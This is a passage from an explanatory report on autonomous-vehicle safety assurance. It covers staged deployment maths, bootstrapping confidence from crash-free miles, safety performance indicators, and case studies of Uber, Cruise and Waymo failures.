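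Positive trust balance differs from releasing early and fixing faults later because the developer must expect the ADS to be safer than human drivers from the first day. Both approaches involve uncertainty and promised improvements. Suppose an ADS has either a fifth of the human rate of serious-injury crashes or three times that rate. Its expected rate is below the human rate only if the chance of the higher rate is under about 29%. At 10%, a developer could consider release under positive trust balance. A developer following ISO 21448 would probably keep testing, because a 10% chance of tripling serious injuries is hard to call sufficiently low. At 40%, the expected rate is above the human rate, so only a developer relying on later fixes would release the ADS.

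### How safe operation supports the next stage

Developers commonly start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out how much confidence this practice justifies. They calculate the chance that the next stage will pass without a mishap, rather than estimating a crash rate.

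Let *P* be the probability, before any driving, that the system has no fault that would cause a mishap. Let *k* be the length of the next stage divided by the length of all past driving, and let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have completed the past driving without a mishap. If there have been no mishaps so far, the chance of none in the next stage is

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(1 + *k*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

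Nobody knows *x*, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest confidence in a failure-free next stage. A very bad system would probably have failed already, and a nearly perfect one would probably get through the next stage too, so the worst case lies between them. If *P* is 90% and the next stage is five times as long as all past driving, the worst case is a system that had a 69% chance of getting through the past driving without failure. Confidence in the next stage is then at least 94%.

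Bishop and colleagues also calculated how much prior confidence a developer needs in order to be 95% confident of a clean next stage:

| Length of next stage compared with all past driving | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| A fifth | 50% |
| Equal | 82% |
| Five times | 92% |
| 100 times | 95% |

A developer that starts with 50% confidence can therefore extend the driving only in small steps, while one that starts with 82% can double the total each time. In the last row, past driving contributes almost nothing, and the developer is relying on what it believed before driving began.

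These lengths are in miles, so a growing fleet covers them faster. Suppose 50 cars each drive 4,000 miles a month for six months, or 1.2 million miles in total, without a mishap. A developer with 82% prior confidence can then be 95% confident about the next 1.2 million miles. The same 50 cars would take another six months to drive that distance, but 200 cars would take six weeks. Bishop and colleagues give an example of five vehicles that operate for two years in a restricted environment, such as a mine. If the developer then adds ten vehicles a month, the period it can be confident about falls from ten years to ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the period falls to about 15 months instead.

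The method suits early pilots better than large city fleets. Few people would claim that a city ADS might have no dangerous faults, so Bishop and colleagues allow the weaker belief that its mishap rate is low enough to add little risk during the next stage. In their example, a developer who is 80% sure that the rate is no more than one per 100 million kilometres, and who wants 90% confidence in each stage, can run one test car for a month, then three, then nine. They consider the approximation acceptable only for about the first 100 vehicle-months. Even an ADS with a fifth of the human serious-injury rate would have a 5% chance of a serious-injury crash within 1.2 million miles.

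A single mishap also eliminates all confidence under this method. Past driving is useful evidence only if the next stage resembles it, so a summer without mishaps is poor evidence of safety in winter.

In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman objects that expansion based on testing exposure puts the public at undue risk, even when the developer argues that the system is "probably perfect". He proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead. One way to do this would be to allow expansion only if field data supported the claims in the case, regardless of how many miles the fleet had driven without a crash. His objection does not affect the mathematics but does apply to the starting belief, because a developer that is 82% confident only out of optimism will keep expanding until the fleet hurts somebody.

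### A worked release decision

Suppose a developer has finished its safety case and believes there is a 90% chance that its ADS has 0.2 times the human rate of serious-injury crashes, and a 10% chance that it has 3 times that rate. If the human rate is 0.21 per million miles, the two possible ADS rates are 0.042 and 0.63 per million miles. The expected rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 3, or 0.48 times the human rate. The 3-times scenario accounts for more than 60% of the expected crashes.

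After *T* million miles without a serious-injury crash, Bayes' theorem gives the odds of the bad case as

(1/9) × *e*^(−0.588*T*)

where 1/9 is the starting odds and 0.588 is the difference between the two rates. The table compares this reduction in doubt with the harm at each scale.

| Miles driven | Crashes expected in the bad case | Crashes expected in the good case | Crashes expected with human drivers | Chance of the bad case if there are no crashes |
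|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 7.6% |
| 5 million | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.6% |
| 50 million | 32 | 2.1 | 11 | under 0.1% |

Half a million miles without a serious-injury crash is weak evidence of safety, because even the bad ADS would have a 73% chance of that record. But a deployment limited to that distance can do little harm, and it is mainly useful for finding frequent faults and checking that the monitoring works. Five million miles without such a crash would almost rule out the bad ADS, but the bad ADS would be expected to have about three serious-injury crashes over that distance if nobody stopped it.

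Each serious-injury crash multiplies the odds of the bad case by 15, the ratio of the two rates. One crash in the first half million miles would raise the chance of the bad case from 10% to 55%. With one crash in five million miles, the chance would be 8%. One crash offsets the evidence from about 4.6 million miles without one.

A bad ADS would drive 1.6 million miles on average before its first serious-injury crash, whatever the size of the fleet. A small fleet helps because it drives fewer miles while people work out what the crash means. If the developer takes a month to recognise that the ADS is bad and stop driving, and each car covers 4,000 miles in that time, a fleet of 50 cars would have about 0.1 further serious-injury crashes on average, a fleet of 200 would have 0.5, and a fleet of 1,000 would have 2.5.

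A limit on miles also controls total harm, which can rise even when the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the crash rate per million miles fell.

The example is simplified because it allows only two crash rates. An ADS as safe as human drivers would have a 35% chance of driving five million miles without a serious-injury crash, so a clean record over that distance would not show that a real vehicle is five times as safe.

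### A staged plan

The plan below applies these figures to a fleet whose cars each drive 4,000 miles a month. It starts after testing with safety drivers, which has its own risks. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a supervisor's task can become harder as the ADS improves.

| Stage | Fleet and ODD | Mileage limit | Conditions for expansion | Conditions for stopping |
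|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cars in one district, in dry daylight, up to 35 mph | 0.5 million (2.5 months) | No serious-injury crash; near misses no more frequent than predicted; monitoring has caught known test faults | Any serious-injury crash, or any event that contradicts an essential claim |
| 2 | 200 cars across the city, adding night and rain | 4.5 million more (about 6 months) | The same, with enough miles in darkness and rain | The same; return to 50 cars only after an investigation |
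| 3 | 1,000 cars, adding a second city | 20 million more (5 months) | Fewer than three serious-injury crashes, and separate results for each city | A third such crash, or a single one that reveals a fault likely to recur |

A good ADS has a 98% chance of staying within the crash limit in the first stage, 83% in the second and 95% in the third. A bad one has a 73% chance in the first stage and 6% in the second, and would almost never stay within the limit in the third. About one good ADS in six will therefore have a serious-injury crash in the second stage through bad luck, so such a crash should lead to a pause and an investigation, after which the developer may be able to resume.

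The wider ODD in the second stage weakens the evidence from the first, because dry daylight driving shows little about rain at night. In the example, discarding the first half million miles makes little difference, since 4.5 million clean miles would still cut the chance of the bad case to 0.8%. But if only 2% of those miles were in rain, the developer would have 90,000 rainy miles, far too few to rule out a high crash rate in rain.

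Staging also has a downside if the ADS is safer than human drivers. Over the first eight months, 1,000 cars could have driven 32.5 million miles, instead of the five million driven under staging. If humans drive the other 27.5 million miles, they will have four or five more serious-injury crashes than the ADS would. This is a reason to end each stage once it has produced the evidence it was meant to provide. However, few developers could safely run 1,000 cars on the first day, because they would need maintenance staff, remote assistants and people to handle incidents. Waymo reviews this operational readiness separately from the software.

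Waymo's published process has the same basic elements as this plan, without the numbers. The company sets targets before each evaluation, introduces a new version gradually and watches for unexpected behaviour. It also limits mileage by city, because the same ODD can involve different risks in different places. For example, a version may be approved for a certain intensity of rain, but rain of that intensity may be much more common in one city than another.

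Setting the conditions for release early makes them harder to relax later. Loba, Graubohm and Maurer (2024), in *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes*, tried this with four research vehicles demonstrated to the public on a test track in 2023, three of them carrying passengers. Their process had five stages, starting with manual driving at about 5 kilometres per hour. During the concept phase, the team decided what evidence each stage would need. A committee, advised by an outside certification agency, then had to approve each step. Loba and colleagues report that the process improved communication about risk within the project and exposed conflicts in the design. Agreeing on evidence in advance should also work in a city, although a city is much more complex than a test track.

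Regulators also set minimum mileages, but these can be too small to provide much evidence about serious injuries. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a minimum of 50,000 miles for light vehicles in each testing phase, first with a safety driver and then without. In the worked example, 50,000 clean miles would reduce the chance of the bad case only from 10% to 9.7%. Driving the minimum mileage can reveal gross failures, but most of the assurance about rare harm has to come from the safety case, which California now also requires.

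### Restarting after a stop

A plan needs conditions for restarting as well as for stopping, as Waymo's freeway service shows. Waymo began driverless service on California freeways in November 2025, paused it in May 2026 and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). During the pause it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because the software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. Then three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also suspended freeway service in its other markets.

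Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, so the service could have continued under a rule based only on crashes. Stopping was still reasonable, because people work in freeway construction zones and the vehicles had entered them again after the company's corrective action. Waymo's very good record on surface streets is weak evidence of safety in these zones, which combine high speeds with people on foot.

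Waymo's school bus violations are another reason to be cautious about fixes. The company updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

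Showing that a fix works can take a long time if the only evidence comes from driving on public roads. Waymo told Fox Business that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 such encounters. To show with 95% confidence that an update has made it ten times rarer, the company would need three million encounters without a failure, or 300 days at that pace. Freeway encounters are a small part of the total, so collecting evidence about them would take even longer. A developer should therefore recreate the failures on a test track, vary the signs and lane layouts, and then return to freeways with safety drivers. Waymo has said it will continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

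Narrowing the ODD is faster than repairing the software. On the day a Waymo entered a flooded road in April 2026, the company excluded more conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, although it did not yet have a permanent fix. This response was sensible but incomplete. A month later, Waymo paused service in Atlanta after its cars encountered floodwater there. A restriction is itself a safety claim because it works only if the company recognises the excluded conditions in time.

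### What a software update resets

Strictly, the bootstrapping calculation applies only to a system that does not change. An updated ADS might be better or worse, so a cautious reviewer could set its count of clean miles back to zero. A fleet that changes its software every month would then never accumulate much evidence.

Bishop and colleagues suggest that if a developer can show convincingly that an update does not reduce safety, it can count the old version's clean miles as though the new version had driven them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later research that combines evidence from driving before a change with prior confidence that the system has no faults, which helps when there are few miles after the change. These methods still depend on evidence about the update itself. A better average score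 in simulation is not enough if the new version handles rare situations worse.

In the worked example, suppose each update has a 2% chance of turning a good ADS into a bad one. After five million clean miles, one update raises the chance of the bad case from 0.6% to 2.6%. The fleet would need another 2.6 million clean miles to bring it back to 0.6%, which would take 200 cars more than three months. With monthly updates, the chance of the bad case would settle into a range of about 3% to 5%, no matter how many clean miles the fleet drove. The developer could lower it by updating less often, testing each update more thoroughly, or separating urgent repairs from new features.

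Releasing an update to part of the fleet first helps detect frequent faults. If 50 cars use a new version for two weeks, they will drive about 100,000 miles. A fault that makes them run a stop sign once in 10,000 miles would probably appear about ten times. But if the version had serious-injury crashes at three times the human rate, there would be only a 6% chance of seeing one in those miles. Koopman's objection to bootstrapping in general, which he also applies to phased updates, is therefore correct for rare harm.

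How much safety evidence a developer must gather again should depend on what changed. A map correction may require only tests of the affected streets. A new perception model should restart the mileage count unless the developer has strong evidence that it is no worse than the old one, and it should begin in a small part of the fleet. If the developer adds freeways, the surface-street evidence still holds, but the developer needs new evidence for freeways. New sensors or a new vehicle can affect almost everything, and Waymo may add special reviews for such changes. California law also ties requirements to the type of change. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation, require a modified permit and trigger further mileage and safety case requirements.

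### Can outsiders verify a safety culture?

Positive trust balance depends on the developer behaving well after release, which is hard for outsiders to check. They can read a company's policies but seldom see how managers treat an engineer who wants to delay a launch. Loba and colleagues note that manufacturers keep their release documents private, and that Waymo had not disclosed what it requires before removing safety drivers. Waymo's later paper explains who approves a release but gives no numerical targets. In the talk *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman (2023) said that the car industry lacks a strong safety culture and is reluctant to commit to its own standards.

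Past behaviour is the best available evidence of whether people at a company can stop operations. Waymo narrowed its ODD on the day of the April flood and voluntarily paused its freeway service in May, which suggests that people there can. But it resumed freeway driving with a remedy that proved inadequate, and a regulator imposed the November ban. Waymo's record is mixed, though far better than Cruise's concealment in 2023.

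A developer could make its promises easier to check by giving a regulator its stopping conditions before each stage. An inspector would then need to know only whether a condition had occurred and whether the fleet had stopped. If a developer refuses, a reviewer should give little weight to its safety culture and allow it fewer miles.

### Commercial pressure to expand

Companies have strong reasons to expand quickly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026), Waymo was providing 500,000 rides a week in May 2026 and aimed to exceed a million by the end of the year, with freeways and airports important to its growth. In the weeks around the California ban, the truck developer Aurora announced plans for 200 more driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and 30,000 by 2030 (Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026)). Koopman considers who decides on deployment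 to be the main ethical issue in the field, because companies face heavy pressure to deploy and lack independent technical oversight.

This pressure can distort a decision even if nobody falsifies data. Suppose the ADS in the worked example has its first serious-injury crash after three million miles, which puts the chance of the bad case at 22%. A manager who wants to continue can correctly say that the crash was probably bad luck. But 22% is more than twice the chance the company accepted at release, when it planned to run only 50 cars. If the company waits until after the crash to decide what such a crash means, the manager's argument will be hard to resist.

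Pressure can also encourage caution, because a serious crash may drive customers away or force the company to close. That incentive is weaker for a company that is running out of money and needs to show growth soon, so external limits are useful. Under its new rules, the California DMV can restrict an operator's fleet size, locations, speed and weather conditions without banning the operator altogether.

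### The public carries the remaining risk

The expected rate of 0.48 times the human rate is an average that reflects the developer's uncertainty. The actual rate in the pilot district will be either 0.2 or 3 times the human rate, and people there bear the consequences if the developer was too optimistic. Koopman argues that putting automated vehicles on the road sooner does not justify increasing the risk to other road users, who did not agree to it. A defender of the pilot can answer that, on the available evidence, the pilot is more likely to reduce their risk than to increase it.

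The mileage limit makes that answer stronger. In the first stage, a bad ADS would cause about 0.2 more serious-injury crashes than human drivers. If 50,000 residents shared that extra risk equally, each would face about one additional chance in 240,000 of being in such a crash. Releasing 1,000 cars in the same district for the same period would make the extra risk 20 times as high.

Koopman has suggested a much larger safety margin, with vehicles 100 times as safe as human drivers. One factor of ten would allow for uncertainty and the other for changes in who is harmed. The ADS in the example would fail that test even in the good case, and so would Waymo's, judging by its record on serious-injury crashes so far. Requiring this margin before release would rule out almost any pilot, so it is easier to defend as a target for a large fleet than as a condition for releasing 50 cars.

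A developer can also reduce the unfairness by choosing a pilot district where the risk to pedestrians is low and arranging enough insurance to compensate anyone its vehicles injure. California already requires proof that a company can pay damages. Koopman also wants companies to publish their safety predictions and involve the people affected. In this example, that would mean telling residents before the first driverless ride that the developer saw a 10% chance of its cars being three times as dangerous as human drivers.

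## Monitoring the fleet and correcting the safety case

Every safety case contains predictions about how the vehicles will behave in service, and some of those predictions will be wrong. UL 4600 therefore requires developers to attach safety performance indicators (SPIs) to claims in the case. An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold shows that its claim is false.

### How to build a safety performance indicator

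Most things a company measures are not SPIs. Koopman's post *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* gives the example of smooth cornering, which passengers value but which may have little to do with crashes. A sensor's error rate is an SPI only if it has a threshold that comes from the safety case, because whether a camera can safely miss 1% of pedestrians depends on how many of those the other sensors detect. An SPI can also measure people's work, such as maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs.

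Consider an invented fleet of 200 cars, each of which meets 50 occupied pedestrian crossings a day. The safety case allows one collision per 10 million occupied crossings. If one failure to give way in 100 ends in a collision, the fleet can have at most one failure per 100,000 crossings. The developer then has everything it needs for an SPI:

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within its ODD, the ADS gives way to pedestrians at marked crossings |
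| Measurement | Failures to give way per 100,000 occupied crossings, counted from recordings by software that does not rely on the car's own detections |
| Threshold | 1 per 100,000 |
| Response to any failure | An engineer reviews the recording within a day |
| Response to a breach | All cars slow to 15 mph at crossings until engineers have found the cause and tested a fix |

One failure does not show that the failure rate is too high. Koopman gives the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. A car's incident may be the one that the budget allows, so judging the rate requires looking at the whole fleet's history.

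The fleet in the example encounters 10,000 occupied crossings a day, so an ADS at its limit would fail about once every ten days. The table shows how many failures the developer needs to see before chance is an unlikely explanation, meaning that an ADS at the limit would have less than a 5% probability of reaching that number. The last column gives the probability that an ADS with three times the permitted failure rate would reach it.

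| Period | Failures expected at the limit | Failures needed to show a breach | Chance of catching an ADS at three times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 | 2 | 4% |
| 10 days | 1 | 4 | 35% |
| 30 days | 3 | 7 | 79% |
| 100 days | 10 | 16 | over 99% |

A month of data would usually expose the bad ADS. By then it would have failed about nine times, with roughly a 9% chance that one of those failures had led to a collision. Checking the count every day makes a false alarm more likely, so daily checks need a somewhat stricter rule.

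If engineers replay a recorded failure in simulation and the ADS fails in the same way every time, they have found a fault and can fix it after one event. They need to wait for the event count only for failures that nobody can reproduce or explain.

An SPI can also stay below its threshold while the claim it monitors is false. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues describe this as a basic limit of the method in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). In the example, the software that reviews recordings might fail to detect people in wheelchairs, and the count would then omit every failure to give way to them. A large safety case has too many claims for each to have its own SPI, so the developer must choose which to monitor.

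UL 4600 requires developers to record which version of the system produced the data. Suppose 20 of the 200 cars receive an update that raises their failure rate to five times the limit, while the other 180 stay at half the limit. The fleet average is 0.95 per 100,000, just under the limit, and only a separate count for the new version would reveal the problem.

After a breach, Ratiu and colleagues expect the developer to consider changes to the safety case, operations and the vehicle. Operational changes are the fastest and range from driving more slowly to grounding the fleet. The time available depends partly on fleet size, since 2,000 cars with the same fault would meet as many crossings in one day as 200 would in ten.

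The limit of one failure per 100,000 crossings also depends on the assumption that only one failure in 100 ends in a collision. If worn brakes raised that share to one in 50, the same number of failures would cause twice as many collisions. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) proposes connecting measurements to the risk model behind a system's safety architecture, so that engineers can trace how such a change affects the overall risk.

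### When near misses give a useful warning

A failure to give way is a leading indicator because most such failures hurt nobody. Collisions are a lagging indicator. To catch the bad ADS from collisions alone with the same 79% probability, the developer would have to wait 3,000 days, or more than eight years, by which time the fleet would have had about nine collisions. Under UL 4600, a developer may not rely on lagging indicators alone.

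Uber's fatal crash in Tempe in 2018 shows how little can separate a near miss from a death. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) analysed 48 reports and other documents about the crash. The car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but its software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. With each change it lost the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to reduce false alarms. Police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to clear the car.

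Uber's cars had driven that test circuit about 50,000 times, and their safety drivers regularly encountered people crossing away from marked crossings. The company could have counted how often the software reclassified a person as the car approached, and measured how long safety drivers looked away from the road. A camera in the car recorded the driver in the fatal crash looking away for 34% of the time the car was moving, but Uber had no system for monitoring drivers' attention. Staff also had no power to halt testing over a safety concern, so an indicator might have given a warning that nobody could act on.

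Near misses become misleading when the link between them and harm changes. Suppose an update to the ADS in the crossing example halves the number of failures to give way, but the remaining failures happen at higher speed, so that one in 20 ends in a collision instead of one in 100. The SPI would improve from 1 to 0.5 per 100,000, but the collision rate would rise to two and a half times the limit. The fleet would have only one collision every 400 days on average, so the developer could believe for a year that the update had made the cars safer. Recording the speed and distance of each failure would reveal the change much sooner.

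UL 4600 highly recommends checking leading indicators against the harm that later occurs and adjusting them if they predict it badly. This check is slow if the harm is rare, and it cannot help with crashes of a kind that produces no near misses. If the data come from the vehicle's own perception, the log will omit near misses with people the vehicle failed to detect. To find those, the developer needs another source, such as a camera at a crossing or complaints from the public.

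### Who watches, and who acts

Near misses are useful only if they reach somebody with the authority to respond. Burton and McDermid divide this work into three layers:

| Layer | Who acts | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical system and the people working with it | Monitoring software in the vehicle, safety drivers, remote assistants | Unfamiliar sensor data, failing components, low confidence | Slow down, stop or take over a decision |
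| Operating organisation | The operator and manufacturer | New kinds of event, changes in how often people intervene, assumptions that no longer hold | Collect more evidence, change the software, narrow the ODD or revise the safety case |
| Regulation | Regulators and the bodies that write standards | Gaps between predicted and actual risk, causes of crashes and near misses, trends across companies | Require a correction, restrict operation or change the rules |

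The layers need different kinds of information. Monitoring software has to respond within a fraction of a second, and Burton and McDermid argue that it should use a fundamentally different model of the world from the system it monitors. Otherwise, both could fail on the same scene. An operator can compare thousands of trips and discover, for example, that remote assistants have begun to intervene more often because roadworks have changed the streets. A regulator can also compare companies. If only one manufacturer has too many crashes, the regulator can work with that manufacturer, but if all of them do, the technical rules may be at fault.

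At every layer, people have to tell a lasting change from a temporary one, and Burton and McDermid give no formula for this. They also admit that leading indicators are hard to find. Engineers often recognise a warning sign only after analysing a failure, and a complex system can change its behaviour so suddenly that no trend appears beforehand. Burton and McDermid suggest that regulators start with fleet totals of human interventions, software updates and changes to the safety case. These figures are ambiguous, since a company that reports many changes might have an unsafe vehicle or might just correct mistakes quickly.

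Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators too. Their "meta-SPIs" would raise an alarm if someone was hurt without any lower-level SPI crossing its threshold, if new breaches arrived before engineers had analysed the previous ones, or if the same SPI failed again after a fix. The proposal has no field results yet, but failures at Cruise and Waymo show why a company would want such alarms.

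### Cruise drove on after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In its recall filing, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact, so it tried to leave the traffic lane.

Pulling over is often sensible, because a car that stops in traffic can cause another crash. But the design assumed that the ADS could tell what it had hit and where that person or object was afterwards. An SPI for this assumption would compare the car's classification of every contact, however minor, with what a person found in the recording. If the software misjudged one contact in ten, a review of 30 contacts would have a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. Another SPI could count how often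 a car moved after a contact before anyone had confirmed that nobody was under or beside it.

Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might recur only once in 10 million to 100 million miles, so waiting for a trend in injuries would not have worked. It recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after such a crash.

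Cruise staff also failed to tell regulators about the dragging when they met them the day after the crash and played a video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had expected officials to see what happened from the video without an explanation, although connection problems interrupted it in some meetings. The firm found no proof that staff had set out to deceive regulators, but it blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards them. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and in 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

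In Burton and McDermid's terms, the operating organisation had the information and did not pass it to the regulatory layer. A company could also monitor whether its incident reports are complete by having someone outside the incident team compare each report with the full recording before it is sent. Any omission that changed the account of who was hurt or how would count as a breach. The threshold would be zero breaches, because regulators who receive an incomplete account cannot judge whether the rest of the fleet is safe.

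### Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's software also tries to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. These two aims conflicted in autumn 2025. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while the arm was still out.

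The cars already had features meant to avoid obstructing buses, so the event disproved the assumption that changing prediction would leave the cars' behaviour around school buses intact. A suitable SPI would count, for each software version, how many times a car moves off before the stop arm retracts per thousand encounters with a stopped school bus. The new version's rate would have risen above the old one's as the release spread through the fleet.

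Waymo's field monitoring caught the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a bus. In October, engineers investigated an increase in such events and found the cause. A company committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it in 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations for the behaviour but no collisions.

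The last repair came eight weeks after the first known case. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reported that the fleet drove about 2 million miles a week, or roughly 16 million miles in that time. Waymo could have reduced the risk sooner by keeping its cars away from school bus routes when children were travelling. Education Week (2026) reported that Austin's school district repeatedly asked the company to stop operating at those times.

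The district's bus drivers had reported no violations, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. After a similar case in Atlanta became public, school officials checked video from the buses' stop-arm cameras and found violations going back to the first week of classes in August. Waymo's faulty release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September, so some of the violations may have had another cause.

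The violations continued after the fix. Austin had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes one on 12 January in which an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

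The safety case also needed a claim that remote assistants answer such questions correctly, with its own SPI, because a better prediction model would not have prevented that mistake. Reviewers could check a sample of answers against the recordings. If they found no errors in 1,000 answers, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 0.3%, though the sample would need to include many answers about school buses.

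The 12 January case also shows the danger of setting the threshold by the human rate. Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. If drivers do this often, Waymo's cars could break the law regularly and still break it less often than people do. Waymo's safety board looked at figures for human drivers before deciding on the recall in December, and it recalled the cars anyway. A claim that the ADS obeys the school bus law needs a much stricter limit than the human rate.

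Another car passed an Austin bus on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall was adequate. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, as Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported. At the previous autumn's rate of 12 citations in just over seven weeks, Waymo would have received more than 30 between April and early November, even excluding the summer holiday. The lack of citations is therefore good evidence of improvement if police and schools have kept issuing them in the same way, although violations that no camera records don't lead to citations.

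A meta-SPI for ineffective fixes would have raised an alarm at the first violation after 17 November. The company could then have restricted its cars around schools while it looked for further causes. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the investigators' final report to take 12 to 24 months, by which time the fleet will be running different software.

### Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco

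On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark, and some Waymo vehicles stopped at or in the middle of intersections. The company suspended its service (Fortune, 2025).

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. The outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

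An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars together normally send 10 requests a minute and the assistants can answer 40, leaving three quarters of their capacity spare. In a power cut, each car meets a dark signal every two minutes and requests help at one in ten of them, which adds 50 requests a minute. After ten minutes, about 150 cars are standing still, and a new request takes nearly four minutes to reach an assistant.

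The failed assumption was that cars would need help at different times. Monitoring the average waiting time would have given no warning, because waits would have been short until the power went out. A better SPI would compare the assistants' capacity with the largest number of requests that a plausible emergency could cause, and the operator could measure both in a drill. In the example, the company could prevent the backlog by hiring 50% more assistants or by halving the share of dark signals at which the cars request help. Waymo chose the second kind of change, an update that gives its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark signals more decisively.

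On 4 July 2026 the fleet blocked streets again, this time when a fireworks display drew more than 100,000 people to the waterfront. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote in a letter quoted by KQED, a local broadcaster, that Waymos had trouble with the growing crowds and traffic even before the display began. By the end they were stuck in traffic lanes, with buses trapped behind them. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reported that dozens of cars stalled and several ran out of battery. One drove over a lit firework and caught fire.

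An update for dark traffic lights could not have prevented this, because the lights were working. The July event disproved the broader assumption that a car unable to make progress can safely wait where it is. Waiting uses battery power, and a car with a flat battery needs a tow truck that may be stuck in the same traffic. Waymo could have set a limit on the number of its stationary cars within half a mile of one another and a minimum battery level for any of its cars near a large event. If either limit was crossed, it would stop sending more cars into the area. Waymo could have applied these limits in advance because the date and place of the fireworks were known, unlike those of a sudden power cut.

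Lurie asked California to make operators prove they are ready before they deploy. According to News Anyway, his four tests cover clearing disabled vehicles, changing routes during emergencies, sharing live data with the city and coping with surges in traffic. Waymo answered that its cars had successfully served other big events, including World Cup matches. That is relevant evidence, but it shows only that the fleet can handle crowds of that size, and an operator needs to know the largest crowd its fleet can handle.

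Four days after the fireworks, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless vehicles about emergency scenes. The regulator had found vehicles driving into active scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. It called this a "functional insufficiency", language close to that of ISO 21448. It also rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", and said it would meet developers by the end of July to hear their solutions.

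The letter contradicts any safety case that treats emergency scenes as too rare to need their own evidence. It names no company and gives no counts, so it cannot show which vehicles interfere most or how often. An operator could measure its own rate by matching its vehicles' positions with fire and ambulance dispatch records, then counting how often they enter a scene or block a crew per thousand scenes they come near. Firefighters can report cases that the car's software did not recognise if they have a simple way to do so. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* reports that a bill in Congress would hold companies accountable for hotlines and training for first responders.

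### Harms that crash rates miss

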